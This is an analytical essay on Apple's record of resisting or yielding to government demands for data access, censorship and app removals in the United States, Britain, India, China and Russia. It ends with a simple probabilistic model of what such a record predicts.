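In October 2015 prosecutors asked James Orenstein, a magistrate judge, for another such order. Orenstein asked for Apple's views instead of signing it, and Apple objected. It conceded that it could extract the data but said being forced to do so would damage customers' trust.

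Orenstein ruled for Apple on 29 February 2016, less than two weeks after Pym's order. The All Writs Act covers only orders "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", and Congress had considered giving the government this kind of power but had not done so. In his view, a court could not use an eighteenth-century statute to grant that power instead. He added that Apple was too remote from Feng's crime and that the burden on it would be unreasonable.

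The government appealed to a district judge but gave up in April, when someone supplied the passcode. Neither Pym's order nor Orenstein's ruling binds other judges, and no appeals court has decided whether courts can use the All Writs Act to make a company break its own security.

By then the question mattered less for newer phones, because since iOS 8 in 2014, Apple's encryption had prevented it from extracting data from a locked phone in the old way. Feng's phone was one of a shrinking number on which Apple could still comply.

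### Backups and the FBI

The next public dispute followed a shooting in December 2019, when a Saudi air force officer killed three American sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, and left two locked iPhones. In January 2020 William Barr, the attorney general, accused Apple of giving no substantive help. Apple replied that it had handed over gigabytes of data, including iCloud backups, and again refused to build a way into the phones. The government didn't seek an order like Pym's, and by May the FBI had opened both phones on its own.

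Apple's refusals to help unlock phones were less absolute than they looked, because Apple could read backups that held much of the same data. A week after Barr's complaint, Reuters reported, citing its sources, that Apple had told the FBI about two years earlier that it planned to offer *end-to-end encryption* for backups. Only the user's own devices would then hold the keys, so Apple could not read the backups. The FBI objected, and Apple dropped the plan.

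Reuters could not establish why Apple dropped the plan. One former employee said that Apple's lawyers had stopped it because the company didn't want officials to attack it for protecting criminals or to use the plan as an excuse for new laws. Another said there might have been a different reason, such as the fear that customers who lost their keys would permanently lose their photos. That fear is reasonable, and Apple had publicly mentioned the problem of forgotten passwords.

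If the FBI's objection did decide the matter, Apple gave way to informal pressure without telling its customers. The government had no order to defend, and outsiders could not have counted the decision as a concession because Apple had never announced the product. Plans abandoned in private leave almost no public record, unlike Apple's court fights, so anyone who judges Apple by its known refusals will tend to overestimate its willingness to refuse.

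Apple eventually offered the encryption. In December 2022, on the day it abandoned photo matching, it announced Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to phone backups, photos, notes and most other iCloud data. The FBI said it was deeply concerned, but Apple went ahead, releasing ADP first in the United States. The FBI's earlier objection may have delayed the encryption by several years, but it did not prevent it.

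### How a British notice works

American prosecutors had to rely on a law written long before computers. The British government has a modern one, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets the Home Secretary give a company a technical capability notice ordering it to maintain access to data. The authorities still need a warrant or another authorisation to obtain any customer's data.

Before giving the notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and then get approval from a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers. Under the Act, as published online by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight, a commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The Home Secretary can then ask the head of the oversight body, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide instead. The government's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025)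 also says a company has a right of review after it receives a notice.

A notice sets a deadline for each step and can require work outside Britain. If the company doesn't comply, the Home Secretary can ask a court for an injunction. The company and its staff need the Home Secretary's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

This secrecy weakens a pledge more than the threat of an injunction does. Customers might never learn that Apple had complied, and if Apple wanted to refuse, it couldn't explain its reasons in an open letter the way Cook did in 2016.

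### The notice of January 2025

The notice stayed secret for only a few weeks. The Washington Post reported on 7 February 2025 that Apple had received it in January, as the judges Singh and Johnson (2025) recounted in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The newspaper said the notice demanded a blanket capability to view fully encrypted material and had no known precedent in a major democracy. It covered users in other countries, including the United States.

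Apple could already read the ordinary iCloud data of any customer who had not turned on ADP, and British authorities could already obtain that data lawfully. The notice required Apple to extend this access to ADP users, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings*. From the Home Office's point of view, this would restore access that Apple's new feature had removed, but it required Apple to build a way into data that it had designed itself to be unable to read.

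Later in February, Apple stopped offering ADP in Britain. New users could no longer turn it on, and existing users would have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, because Apple didn't have the keys to do it for them. Apple promised them a grace period but did not say how long it would last. It told Engadget that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would (*Apple disables iCloud's Advanced Data Protection feature in the UK*).

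### How a withdrawal can keep the promise

Apple's statement remained true after it withdrew Advanced Data Protection (ADP) in Britain. A backdoor in ADP would have secretly allowed others to read data that Apple had told customers only they could read. Apple did not build one, and it told British customers that the protection was no longer available.

But those customers ended up with less protection. Without ADP, Apple holds the keys to their backups, photos, notes, reminders, voice memos and several other kinds of data, and can hand over the contents in response to a valid legal request, as IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explained. A criminal who broke into Apple's systems and stole the keys could read the data too.

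The effect extends to text messages. Apple's messaging service, iMessage, is still end-to-end encrypted in Britain, but Apple's security documentation explains that a standard iCloud backup can include a copy of the key to the user's stored messages. Apple can open that backup and use the key unless ADP is on, in which case only the user can open the backup.

The table compares Apple's options, assuming that the press described the January notice correctly.

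| What Apple does | British user who wants ADP | User elsewhere who has ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps ADP and refuses access | Only the user can read the data | Only the user can read the data |
| Builds the access demanded in January 2025 | Apple can also read it, and the user may not know | Apple can also read it, and the user may not know |
| Withdraws ADP in Britain | Apple can also read it, and the user knows | Only the user can read the data |

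Investigators with a warrant in Britain get much the same result whether Apple builds the access or withdraws ADP. The withdrawal was better for British customers in one respect, because they knew about it and could move sensitive files to another service. People outside Britain gained the most from Apple's refusal, since their encryption stayed intact. The Home Office reportedly wanted access to their data too and had not got it, so withdrawing ADP in Britain did not settle the dispute.

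Most customers noticed no change, because ADP was never on by default. Apple kept selling phones in Britain. It gave up a feature to avoid breaking a promise, a much smaller loss than leaving the market would have been.

### American pressure and a narrower notice

The US government then took up the case. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, wrote in a published letter on 25 February that a British backdoor into Americans' data would be a clear and egregious violation of their privacy. Two days later, after meeting the British prime minister, President Trump told The Spectator, "We told them you can't do this". A few years earlier the FBI had objected to Apple's plan to encrypt the same kind of data, but Washington now defended that encryption, at least against a foreign government's demand.

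By July, British officials were telling the Financial Times that the government wanted a way out. One said the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a backdoor to Americans' encrypted data. The judges who later heard the case set out this sequence in their judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

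Gabbard had spoken only of Americans' data and rights. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The order covered only users in Britain, Rimjhim Singh writes in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*. Two senior British figures told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing for a withdrawal.

The text of the second notice is secret, so its practical effect is uncertain. IBTimes UK described it as a demand that Apple *maintain* its ability to read British users' encrypted backups. Apple already has that ability for anyone without ADP. If that is right, the notice may require little new engineering while ADP stays off, and its main effect may be to stop Apple from bringing ADP back.

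American pressure did more to narrow the British demand than anything Apple is known to have done on its own. It worked because the US government has leverage over Britain and wanted to protect American citizens. British customers had no government with similar leverage to protect them, and a vendor from a small country might not have had one either. An American vendor can't count on this help when the US government makes the demand.

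### The fight over secrecy

Apple had meanwhile gone to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, and asked the tribunal not to list the hearing of 14 March 2025. The judges, Singh and Johnson, called this "a truly extraordinary step" and listed the hearing without the parties' names.

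In April Singh and Johnson also rejected the Home Office's claim that naming Apple would harm national security. This was a notable defeat for the government, because judges must accept such a claim unless it is irrational or legally flawed. But the two judges neither confirmed nor denied that a notice existed.

Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, brought their own claim. In July 2025 the tribunal decided to hear it alongside Apple's on *assumed facts*, meaning that lawyers would argue in public about whether a notice of the reported kind would be lawful, without anyone confirming that Apple had received one. Privacy International's legal director called the government's silence "absurd", according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*.

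That hearing, planned for early 2026, never took place in that form. Liberty (2026) recorded that the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim in October 2025. Carmichael and colleagues attributed the dismissal to a change of circumstances but did not say what had changed. By then, the first demand had reportedly been dropped and replaced. Apple filed a second claim in July 2026.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the Home Office could no longer refuse to confirm the notice. Carmichael and colleagues wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They found that British officials had confirmed the notice to newspapers with authorisation from ministers, senior officials or special advisers. The Home Office said its leak investigations had found no source, but it gave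 the judges no details.

The British government had also made exceptions to its secrecy policy when it suited its diplomacy. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. The judges called such permission a clear departure from the policy.

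The public learned of the notice through a leak, and official confirmation came 21 months later. Without the leak, Apple's withdrawal of ADP would have looked like an unexplained product decision. The secrecy failed because the order was sweeping, the company was famous and an allied government objected. A narrower order to a less prominent supplier might have stayed secret.

The ruling did not cancel the notice or reveal its contents. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reported that ADP remained unavailable in Britain. A government spokesperson responded that Apple had been lawfully helping police and intelligence agencies for several years, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. This is consistent with Apple's position, because Apple answers lawful requests for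 data it can read.

The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* listed Apple's five arguments:

1. The British government can't order a company to intercept communications outside Britain.
2. The Act doesn't let the government dictate which security features a company offers its customers.
3. The Home Office did not consult Apple properly before giving the notice.
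4. The notice interferes disproportionately with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.
5. The government is treating Apple worse than other technology companies.

Stanciuc reported that the tribunal can decide the first two entirely in public. The argument about security features matters most for other vendors. If Apple wins it, the company could presumably offer ADP in Britain again. If Apple loses, a British government will be able to stop companies from giving up access they already have.

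### India's preinstalled app

On 28 November 2025 India's Department of Telecommunications privately ordered Apple and other phone makers to put an existing state-owned app, Sanchar Saathi, on every new phone within 90 days. They also had to send it to phones already in the supply chain through software updates and make sure that users couldn't disable its functions. The department relied on its 2024 telecom cybersecurity rules.

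Sanchar Saathi lets people block a stolen phone, check whether a second-hand one is genuine and report fraudulent calls. These services are useful in a country with a large trade in used and stolen phones. Opposition politicians and privacy groups objected that a compulsory government app could become a means of surveillance, because the government could add functions through an update once the app was on hundreds of millions of phones.

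Reuters revealed the order on 1 December and then reported that Apple did not intend to comply. According to its sources, Apple would tell the government that it follows no such mandate anywhere in the world, because of the risks to privacy and security. Apple did not plan to go to court or make a public statement. Its claim was slightly overstated, since it had accepted a milder arrangement in Russia in 2021.

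The government quickly backed down. The telecommunications minister said that users would be free to delete the app, and on 3 December the department withdrew the order. It said that the app had become popular enough without compulsion, with 14 million downloads.

Apple's reported refusal may have contributed to the government's reversal, but the public outcry was probably at least as important. Other phone makers were also affected, and the opposition had made the order a national controversy within two days. A longer dispute could have been expensive for Apple, because India is a fast-growing market where it assembles more and more of its iPhones, but the government backed down before Apple suffered any known losses.

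On 5 December Reuters reported that the Indian government was considering a proposal from mobile operators to make phone makers keep satellite-assisted location switched on, with no way for users to turn it off. An industry group that represents Apple and Google had objected. Phones already contain the location hardware, so the proposal would remove users' control over an existing function.

### Refusing to build and refusing to extend

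Apple had its strongest argument against a government demand in the San Bernardino case, because the software the FBI wanted did not exist. Creating it would have taken little engineering work, but Apple could tell a judge which employees it would have to assign and how many weeks they would need, and it could object to the code they would have to write.

If Apple had launched its photo-matching system and a court had then ordered it to add one more file of hashes, Neuenschwander could hardly have sworn that the work would take ten people a month to complete. The compelled-speech argument would also have been harder to make, because Apple's engineers would have had little or no code to write. Apple could have made the same promise to refuse, but it would have had much weaker arguments for refusing in court.

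The New York case is closest to that situation. Apple could already extract data from such phones, had done so about 70 times and objected only after a judge asked for its opinion. It deserves some credit, since another extraction would have been easy and nobody outside the case would have noticed. But it won mainly because Congress had not authorised the order, and that argument fails wherever a legislature has passed a suitable law, as Britain's Parliament arguably has.

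The Indian case is better evidence that Apple will sometimes refuse even when compliance needs almost no engineering, since preinstalling an app is routine for a phone maker. But the demand became public within days and was unpopular with many voters, so Apple had little to gain by giving in. A secret order to change one setting would be harder for Apple to refuse.

When Apple holds readable data and receives a valid warrant, it normally hands the data over. It did so with the backups in San Bernardino and Pensacola, and its concessions in China likewise involved services it was already running. Complying with a warrant is lawful and often desirable, because investigators have good reasons to look at a killer's messages. So Apple's most dependable way to refuse has been to remove its own ability to comply, as it did for locked phones in 2014 and for backups in 2022. The British notice puts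 that method in doubt, because a government that can require a company to maintain a capability may be able to forbid it to remove that capability.

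## Where Apple gave way: China, Russia and app removals

In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' data and the encryption keys into China, keeping its ability to comply with government demands. It has since given in to government demands in China and Russia over apps and functions of the phone itself.

### Chinese customers' data

China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, requires operators of important networks to keep personal data inside the country. Related rules allow only Chinese companies to run cloud services. On 28 February 2018 Apple handed operation of iCloud for mainland customers to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government.

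Until then Apple had kept the keys in the United States, so Chinese police who wanted someone's photos had to go through the American legal system. With the keys in China, an order under Chinese law could be enough. Apple told Reuters it had argued against applying the law to iCloud and had lost. It said closing iCloud in China would have left customers with a worse service and less privacy. It also said it had built no backdoor and that Apple, not GCBD, controlled the keys.

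New York Times reporters Jack Nicas, Raymond Zhong and Daisuke Wakabayashi examined the arrangement in *Censorship, Surveillance and Profits* (May 2021), using internal Apple documents and interviews with current and former employees. They reported that state employees physically ran the computers and that the keys were stored in the same data centres as the data they protected. Apple had also given up the key-storage equipment it used elsewhere because China would not approve it.

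American law bars US companies from handing customers' content to the Chinese police. According to Nicas and colleagues, Apple dealt with this by making GCBD the legal owner of the data, so that the authorities could demand it from GCBD. In the three years before the Cybersecurity Law, Apple gave the Chinese authorities no iCloud content and challenged 42 requests. In the three years after, it supplied content in nine cases and challenged three requests.

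Nine cases is a small number for such a large market, but Apple did not disclose how many accounts the cases covered, and the figure may leave out anything officials obtained from GCBD. The reporters found no proof that the government had read customers' data in bulk, though the security experts they consulted doubted that Apple could prevent it. Apple replied that it had never compromised the security of its users in China, still controlled the keys and used its most advanced protections in its data centres there.

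### VPNs, messaging apps and an election

In most countries, iPhone owners can install apps only from Apple's App Store. Apple presented this restriction as protection against malicious and shoddy software. Governments have since used this device-level control to keep out software they dislike, which is the kind of expansion critics feared for photo matching. Android owners can often install a banned app from a website, while iPhone owners usually need an App Store account registered in another country.

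In July 2017 Apple removed virtual private network (VPN) apps from its Chinese store. A VPN gets around blocks on foreign websites by routing a user's traffic through another server, often abroad. China's industry ministry had announced that VPN services needed a government licence. Tim Cook, then chief executive, said that Apple would rather not remove the apps but that "we follow the law wherever we do business". Apple later told two US senators that it had removed 674 VPN apps in China that year.

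In April 2024 Apple removed Meta's WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese App Store, and the messaging apps Signal and Telegram disappeared too. Apple said that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had ordered the removals on national security grounds, and that the company must obey the law even where it disagrees.

Russia relied on threats as well as law. On 17 September 2021, less than six weeks after Apple published its pledge to refuse demands to expand photo matching, Apple and Google removed an app by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Voting in a parliamentary election began that day, and the app told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Russian officials had called the app illegal and threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. The Washington Post later reported that agents had given Google's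 top executive in Moscow 24 hours to remove the app or go to prison, and that Apple's representative had faced similar pressure.

In July 2024, Apple also removed 25 VPN apps at the demand of Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026) reported that about 98 VPN apps were missing from the Russian store, along with apps from the US-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty.

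In March 2026 Apple removed another group of VPN apps, including Streisand and V2Box. One developer published Apple's letter, which said that the app contained material illegal in Russia and would be removed at Roskomnadzor's demand. The regulator had cited the article of Russia's information law that governs its register of banned resources. But RTVI's *«По требованию РКН»: Apple удалила популярные VPN-клиенты из российского App Store* pointed out that no court ruling against the apps had been published and that using a VPN was not in itself illegal. Installed copies kept working but could no longer receive updates. Apple removed another VPN app, Incy, in October, according to The Moscow Times' *Apple возобновила зачистку VPN по требованиям Роскомнадзора* (2026).

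### What the removal counts show

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* reports that the company removed 2,045 apps because of government demands. Russia accounted for 1,213 of them, followed by Vietnam with 335, mainland China with 196, South Korea with 108 and India with 54. The counts for Russia and China have moved in opposite directions.

| Year | Apps removed in Russia | Apps removed in mainland China |
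|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,213 | 196 |
| 2024 | 171 | 1,307 |
| 2023 | 12 | 1,285 |
| 2022 | 7 | 1,435 |

The Russian count rose about sevenfold in one year. Apple does not name the apps, but the Russian investigative outlet iStories believes most were VPNs, according to Meduza (2026).

The fall in removals in China probably wasn't a relaxation. According to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*, 1,131 of the 1,307 apps that Apple removed there in 2024 were games without the required licence. The other 176 are close to the whole Chinese total for 2025, so if few of the 2025 removals were games, removals for other reasons hardly changed.

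These reports count removals, so they don't show how often Apple refuses, but older figures give some idea. In the second half of 2018, governments asked Apple to remove 634 apps, 626 of them in China, and it removed 526, or about five in six (MacRumors, 2019). Nicas and colleagues found that from mid-2018 to mid-2020 Apple granted 91 per cent of China's requests and 40 per cent of those from all other governments combined.

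The counts also miss apps that Apple rejects before any official complains, and a government needs to send fewer demands when Apple anticipates its wishes. Nicas and colleagues reported that Apple trained its reviewers and used special software to find apps that mentioned subjects it considered off limits in China, such as the Tiananmen protests or independence for Tibet. They estimated that about 55,000 apps had disappeared from the Chinese store since 2017, while most remained available elsewhere. Apple disputed the figure and said that many of the apps were unlicensed games.

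### A request from Washington

Apple can also give way when no law requires it to. The app ICEBlock let people alert nearby users to sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants. More than a million people had downloaded it when Apple removed it and similar apps from the App Store on 2 October 2025. Pam Bondi, the attorney general, told Fox News that her department had contacted Apple that day to demand the removal.

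The Justice Department announced no court order and cited no statute that bans such an app. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks, and told the developer, Joshua Aaron, that the app broke its rules on objectionable content because people could use it to harm officers. The concern had some basis, since a gunman had fired on an ICE facility in Dallas a week earlier and officials said he had searched for apps that track agents. Aaron answered that his app was protected speech, no different from map apps that show speed traps, and in December he sued Bondi and other officials.

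Apple had made a very similar removal in Hong Kong in October 2019. It took down HKmap.live, an app that showed police movements during mass protests, the day after a Chinese state newspaper attacked the company for carrying it. Cook told staff that Apple had learned from the Hong Kong police and from users that people had used the app to target individual officers. In both cases Apple presented the removal as a decision under its own rules.

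That choice affects the statistics. Apple's report for 2025 lists 39 apps removed in the United States because of government demands. According to a footnote, all 39 were from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, whose apps an act of Congress had barred. The count excludes ICEBlock, although the attorney general said publicly that she had demanded its removal. Apple's figures therefore omit informal government pressure.

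### Changes on the phone itself

Apple has changed several functions of its products in ways that suit governments, whether or not that was the aim. The evidence that governments demanded these changes is much weaker than the evidence that they demanded app removals.

**Russian apps at set-up.** A Russian law that took effect in April 2021 required smartphone makers to preinstall Russian software. Apple negotiated a milder version, in which the owner of a new iPhone sees a list of Russian apps during set-up and can decline them all.

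iPhones with their region set to mainland China do not show the Taiwan flag emoji. In 2018 the security researcher Patrick Wardle traced crashes on a friend's phone to a fault in the code that hides it. That code was evidently also on phones outside China, where a region setting could activate it. In 2019 Apple removed the flag from the emoji keyboard in Hong Kong and Macau, although phones there could still display it. Apple has cited no law or order for either change.

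AirDrop sends files directly between nearby Apple devices, so there is no server for censors to block. In October 2022 people in China used it to spread slogans from a protest on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. In November Apple released an update that let iPhones sold in mainland China accept files from strangers for only ten minutes at a time. Previously, owners could leave the setting on indefinitely. Apple described the limit as a defence against unwanted files and extended it worldwide a month later. That explanation is plausible, because strangers had long used AirDrop to send people obscene pictures, but it doesn't explain why Apple started in China, weeks after the protest. No government demand for the change is publicly known.

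Apple engraves short messages on some products for customers who order online. In *Engrave Danger* (August 2021), Jeffrey Knockel and Lotus Ruan of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied which messages it refuses. They submitted test phrases to the ordering system in six places and identified the words that caused rejections. They found 1,045 filtered keywords in mainland China, 542 in Hong Kong and 397 in Taiwan, compared with 170 in the United States. Most American entries were slurs and obscenities, but the mainland list covered Chinese leaders, dissidents and terms such as "human rights", and the Hong Kong list included "freedom of the press".

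Knockel and Ruan knew of no law requiring political filtering in Taiwan, and thought much of the filtering in Hong Kong went beyond Apple's legal duties. Some entries were obscure names that also appeared on other companies' lists, which suggested that Apple had copied them without knowing why they were there. Apple's chief privacy officer, Jane Horvath, replied that its teams drew up the lists by considering local law and cultural sensitivities, and that no government agency took part. When Citizen Lab repeated the test in 2022, Apple had dropped the political filtering in Taiwan but not in Hong Kong. An engraving filter is a minor control, but Apple's list began with obscenities and grew to include politics, apparently without an order from anyone.

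But a political entry on a list doesn't prove a government asked for it. In November 2026, Reuters reported that iPhone keyboards have a hidden list of about 100,000 words and phrases they won't suggest. The entries include "Tibetan independence", "united Ireland" and insults aimed at American presidents, according to UA.News' *苹果被曝与iPhone键盘中的隐蔽限制有关*. Apple said that the list prevents offensive suggestions and that users can still type whatever they like.

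### The filter for AI features in China

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, summarises messages, edits photos and helps people write. Apple launched it in the United States in 2024 but had to wait for official approval in China. China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, forbid output that incites subversion or harms national unity.

In February 2025 Bloomberg reported how Apple planned to comply. Apple's own models would run on the phone as they do elsewhere, but a layer of software from the Chinese company Alibaba would censor their output. Only iPhones bought in China would have this layer. AppleInsider's *Alibaba to manipulate Apple Intelligence output in China for censorship* reported that the AI functions would switch off whenever an update was waiting, so that nobody could keep using an outdated filter.

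Code in a test version of iOS 27 fits that account. According to TechNode, it refers to a required "security mechanism" from a local company that the code does not name. The phone would download and update this mechanism automatically, and would process users' requests itself without sending them to Apple or the local company. If the filter works this way, it has fewer limits than Apple designed into photo matching in 2021, except that it does not report on the user.

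| | Photo matching, as planned in 2021 | AI filter for China, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what it looks for | At least two child-safety organisations in separate jurisdictions | One local company, under Chinese rules |
| How changes reach the phone | Inside the operating system, identical worldwide | Automatic download, for China only |
| Effect of a match | Apple can examine an account after about 30 matches | The AI's answer is censored |
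| What leaves the phone | An encrypted voucher for each photo | Anonymous, aggregated data |

Apple would need only a new file to ban new subjects, so the building cost, B, of expanding the banned content would be close to zero. B would be higher for reporting users to the authorities, because Apple would have to add a channel that the test code does not describe.

Apple could also restrict the model itself. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Apple had trained a language model specifically for China with Alibaba's help, according to ARY News' *Apple 'trains' its own AI model for China market* (2026). Limits trained into a model are harder for outsiders to find than limits set by a list, just as a hidden purpose in a hash function is hard to find. Apple must also let the Chinese government approve continuing changes to the models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming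 to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

China's Cyberspace Administration put Apple Intelligence on its list of registered services on 15 July 2026, as The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China* reported. The industry ministry cleared Alibaba's models for several iPhones in October, and Apple began a developer-only trial on 4 November. As of 2 December, the public release had not yet happened, but an update was due that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

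The filter has not yet shipped to the Chinese public, and the evidence that it exists is Bloomberg's report and the test code. Global Times' *Alibaba, Apple partner to bring Qwen to Apple Intelligence* summarised the two companies' 31 October announcement of an optional link to Alibaba's chatbot, Qwen, that asks for the user's consent before it sends anything. The summary mentions no filter on Apple's own models. Whether the developers' version already censors answers, and on which subjects, remains unconfirmed.

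### What Apple stands to lose

Greater China brought in $18.8 billion, or 17 per cent, of Apple's $109.4 billion revenue in the quarter to June 2026, according to figures in Global Times' *Apple Intelligence formally integrates Alibaba's Qwen model on macOS*. The mainland's share is somewhat smaller, because Apple's definition of the region includes Hong Kong and Taiwan. In the financial year to September 2025 the region brought in about $64 billion, or 15 per cent of revenue. Sales there rose by 21 per cent in the quarter to September 2026, so Apple's exposure to the region has been growing again.

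Apple also makes most of its phones in China. Bloomberg estimated that Apple assembled about a fifth of its iPhones in India in the year to March 2025. That share has been rising, and India now supplies many of the phones Apple sells to Americans. But a Chinese order that stopped the assembly lines would still leave Apple short of phones in every market, including those where customers most want it to refuse government demands.

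The Chinese government can also apply pressure by delaying approval. It let domestic rivals such as Huawei sell phones with AI functions for two years while Apple waited for permission to offer its own. More than 110 million iPhones in China can run Apple's AI functions, according to the research firm Omdia. In CNA's *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay*, Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia called Apple's reliance on local partners a "structural concession".

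Apple's compliance in Russia is harder to explain by sales. Apple stopped selling its products there in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, so it had no iPhone revenue to protect when it removed 1,213 apps in 2025. But each removal takes Apple almost no effort, because the mechanism already exists and an employee only has to withdraw the app in one country. In terms of the inequality, R was modest in Russia but B was almost zero, and few customers elsewhere noticed. A vendor that can comply easily may give way even to a government with limited leverage.

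### Apple's defence

Apple's critics sometimes understate its case for staying in China. A Chinese customer who could not buy an iPhone would probably buy a phone from a domestic company, which has even less room to resist the state. iMessage and FaceTime, Apple's video-calling service, have remained end-to-end encrypted in China. In December 2022 Apple also said it would extend Advanced Data Protection to China.

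The defence also has some weight in Russia. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that Apple said in late 2024 that if it disobeyed it might "no longer be able to operate an App Store" there, and that the US government had encouraged it to stay. Closing the store would have cut off every app, including the encrypted messengers and independent news that the Russian opposition relied on. Apple also withdraws an app only in the country whose government demanded it, so a Russian order doesn't affect customers in Germany.

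The encryption protects less than it seems to, though, because the key to stored messages can be in the user's iCloud backup, as in Britain. GCBD runs the data centre that holds Chinese customers' backups. The argument for staying in China, that a censored iPhone is better than no iPhone, can be used to justify each new concession for as long as that remains true. A government that understands this can keep each demand small enough that Apple still has reason to stay.

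### Local law and a promise to refuse

Apple has said "We follow the law wherever we do business" and has pledged that "we will not accede to any government's request." It can refuse an informal request and keep to both statements, because no law obliges it to grant one. In the ICEBlock case, Apple gave way although the law did not require it to. It broke no promise, because the pledge didn't cover apps, but its policy of following local law can't explain the app's removal.

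If a government issues a lawful, binding order to expand a control, Apple can keep its pledge to refuse without breaking the law only if the law lets it switch the control off instead. It did this in Britain when it withdrew Advanced Data Protection. Apple had a similar choice in China in 2018, when it could have closed iCloud there, but it decided that closing it would do too much harm to its customers and itself.

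Photo matching would have been easier to switch off than iCloud, because hardly any customer would have missed it. If Beijing had ordered Apple to match political images too, Apple could have kept its pledge by removing the feature from Chinese phones, as long as Beijing accepted the removal. But a government that wants photo matching can make it a condition of selling phones, as China has done with approval for AI functions. Apple would then have to give up either its pledge or the Chinese market.

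## What a vendor's record predicts

Apple has refused some governments and given in to others. To predict its next decision, a customer would have to work out what the refusals had in common, and there may be too few known cases to do that.

### Apple's cases side by side

In the table, leverage is high if refusing would have put sales, production or staff at serious risk. "Court" means an independent court in which Apple could have fought the demand. Both ratings are judgements, and another reader might rate a few cases differently.

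| Case | Leverage | Capability present | Demand | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Bernardino phone, 2016 | Low | No | Public | Yes | Refused |
| New York phone, 2016 | Low | Yes | Public | Yes | Refused |
| Encrypted backups, about 2018 | Low | Yes | Secret | Yes | Gave way, reportedly |
| Pensacola phones, 2020 | Low | No | Public | Yes | Refused |
| First British notice, 2025 | Low | No | Secret, leaked | Yes | Refused, withdrew feature |
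| Second British notice, 2025 | Low | Yes | Secret, leaked | Yes | Undecided |
| ICEBlock, 2025 | Low | Yes | Public | Yes | Gave way |
| Indian state app, 2025 | High | Yes | Secret, leaked | Yes | Refused, reportedly |
| Chinese app removals, 2017–2024 | High | Yes | Public | No | Gave way |
| Chinese iCloud data, 2018 | High | Yes | Public | No | Gave way |
| Hong Kong police map, 2019 | High | Yes | Public | No | Gave way |
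| Russian apps at set-up, 2021 | High | Yes | Public | No | Gave way in part |
| Navalny's election app, 2021 | High | Yes | Public, with secret threats | No | Gave way |
| Russian VPN removals, 2024–2026 | Low | Yes | Public | No | Gave way |
| Chinese AI filter, 2025–2026 | High | No | Public | No | Giving way, reportedly |

Excluding the undecided British notice, Apple refused five demands and gave way to nine. Access to a court separates the two groups most clearly. Apple refused five of the seven demands where it could turn to a court and none of the seven where it could not. The next clearest difference is whether Apple had to build something new. It refused three of the four demands that required this, but only two of the ten it could meet with what it already had. Apple also refused four of the seven demands made when the government had low leverage over it, and one of the seven made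 when the government had high leverage.

Among the exceptions, Apple gave way on ICEBlock and, reportedly, on backups, although it could have made the government go to court. In both cases it already had the capability and faced informal pressure. The AI filter is the only case in which Apple is reportedly adding something new at a government's insistence. This suggests that the need to build a new capability protects users less when the largest markets are at stake.

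Fourteen decisions by one company can't establish much more than this. Six of the seven high-leverage cases also lacked an independent court, so the table can't separate the effect of leverage from the effect of lacking such a court. A vendor that refused a third of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of giving way in seven cases in a row. That figure assumes the cases are independent, which they may not be, since four of the seven concern China or Hong Kong.

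### Why easy refusals prove little

Suppose there are two kinds of vendor. Firm vendors refuse 90 per cent of low-leverage demands and 80 per cent of high-leverage ones, while yielding vendors refuse 80 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. These rates are illustrative, as nobody has measured them.

An observer who can't tell whether a vendor is firm or yielding starts at even odds. Each time the vendor acts, the observer multiplies the odds that it is firm by the ratio of how often a firm vendor would act that way to how often a yielding one would. A low-leverage refusal has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so three of them multiply the odds by only 1.42. A high-leverage concession has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

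| What the observer has seen | Odds that the vendor is firm | Chance that it is firm | Chance that it refuses the next high-leverage demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Three low-leverage refusals | 1.42 | 59% | 55% |
| The same, then one high-leverage concession | 0.36 | 26% | 36% |

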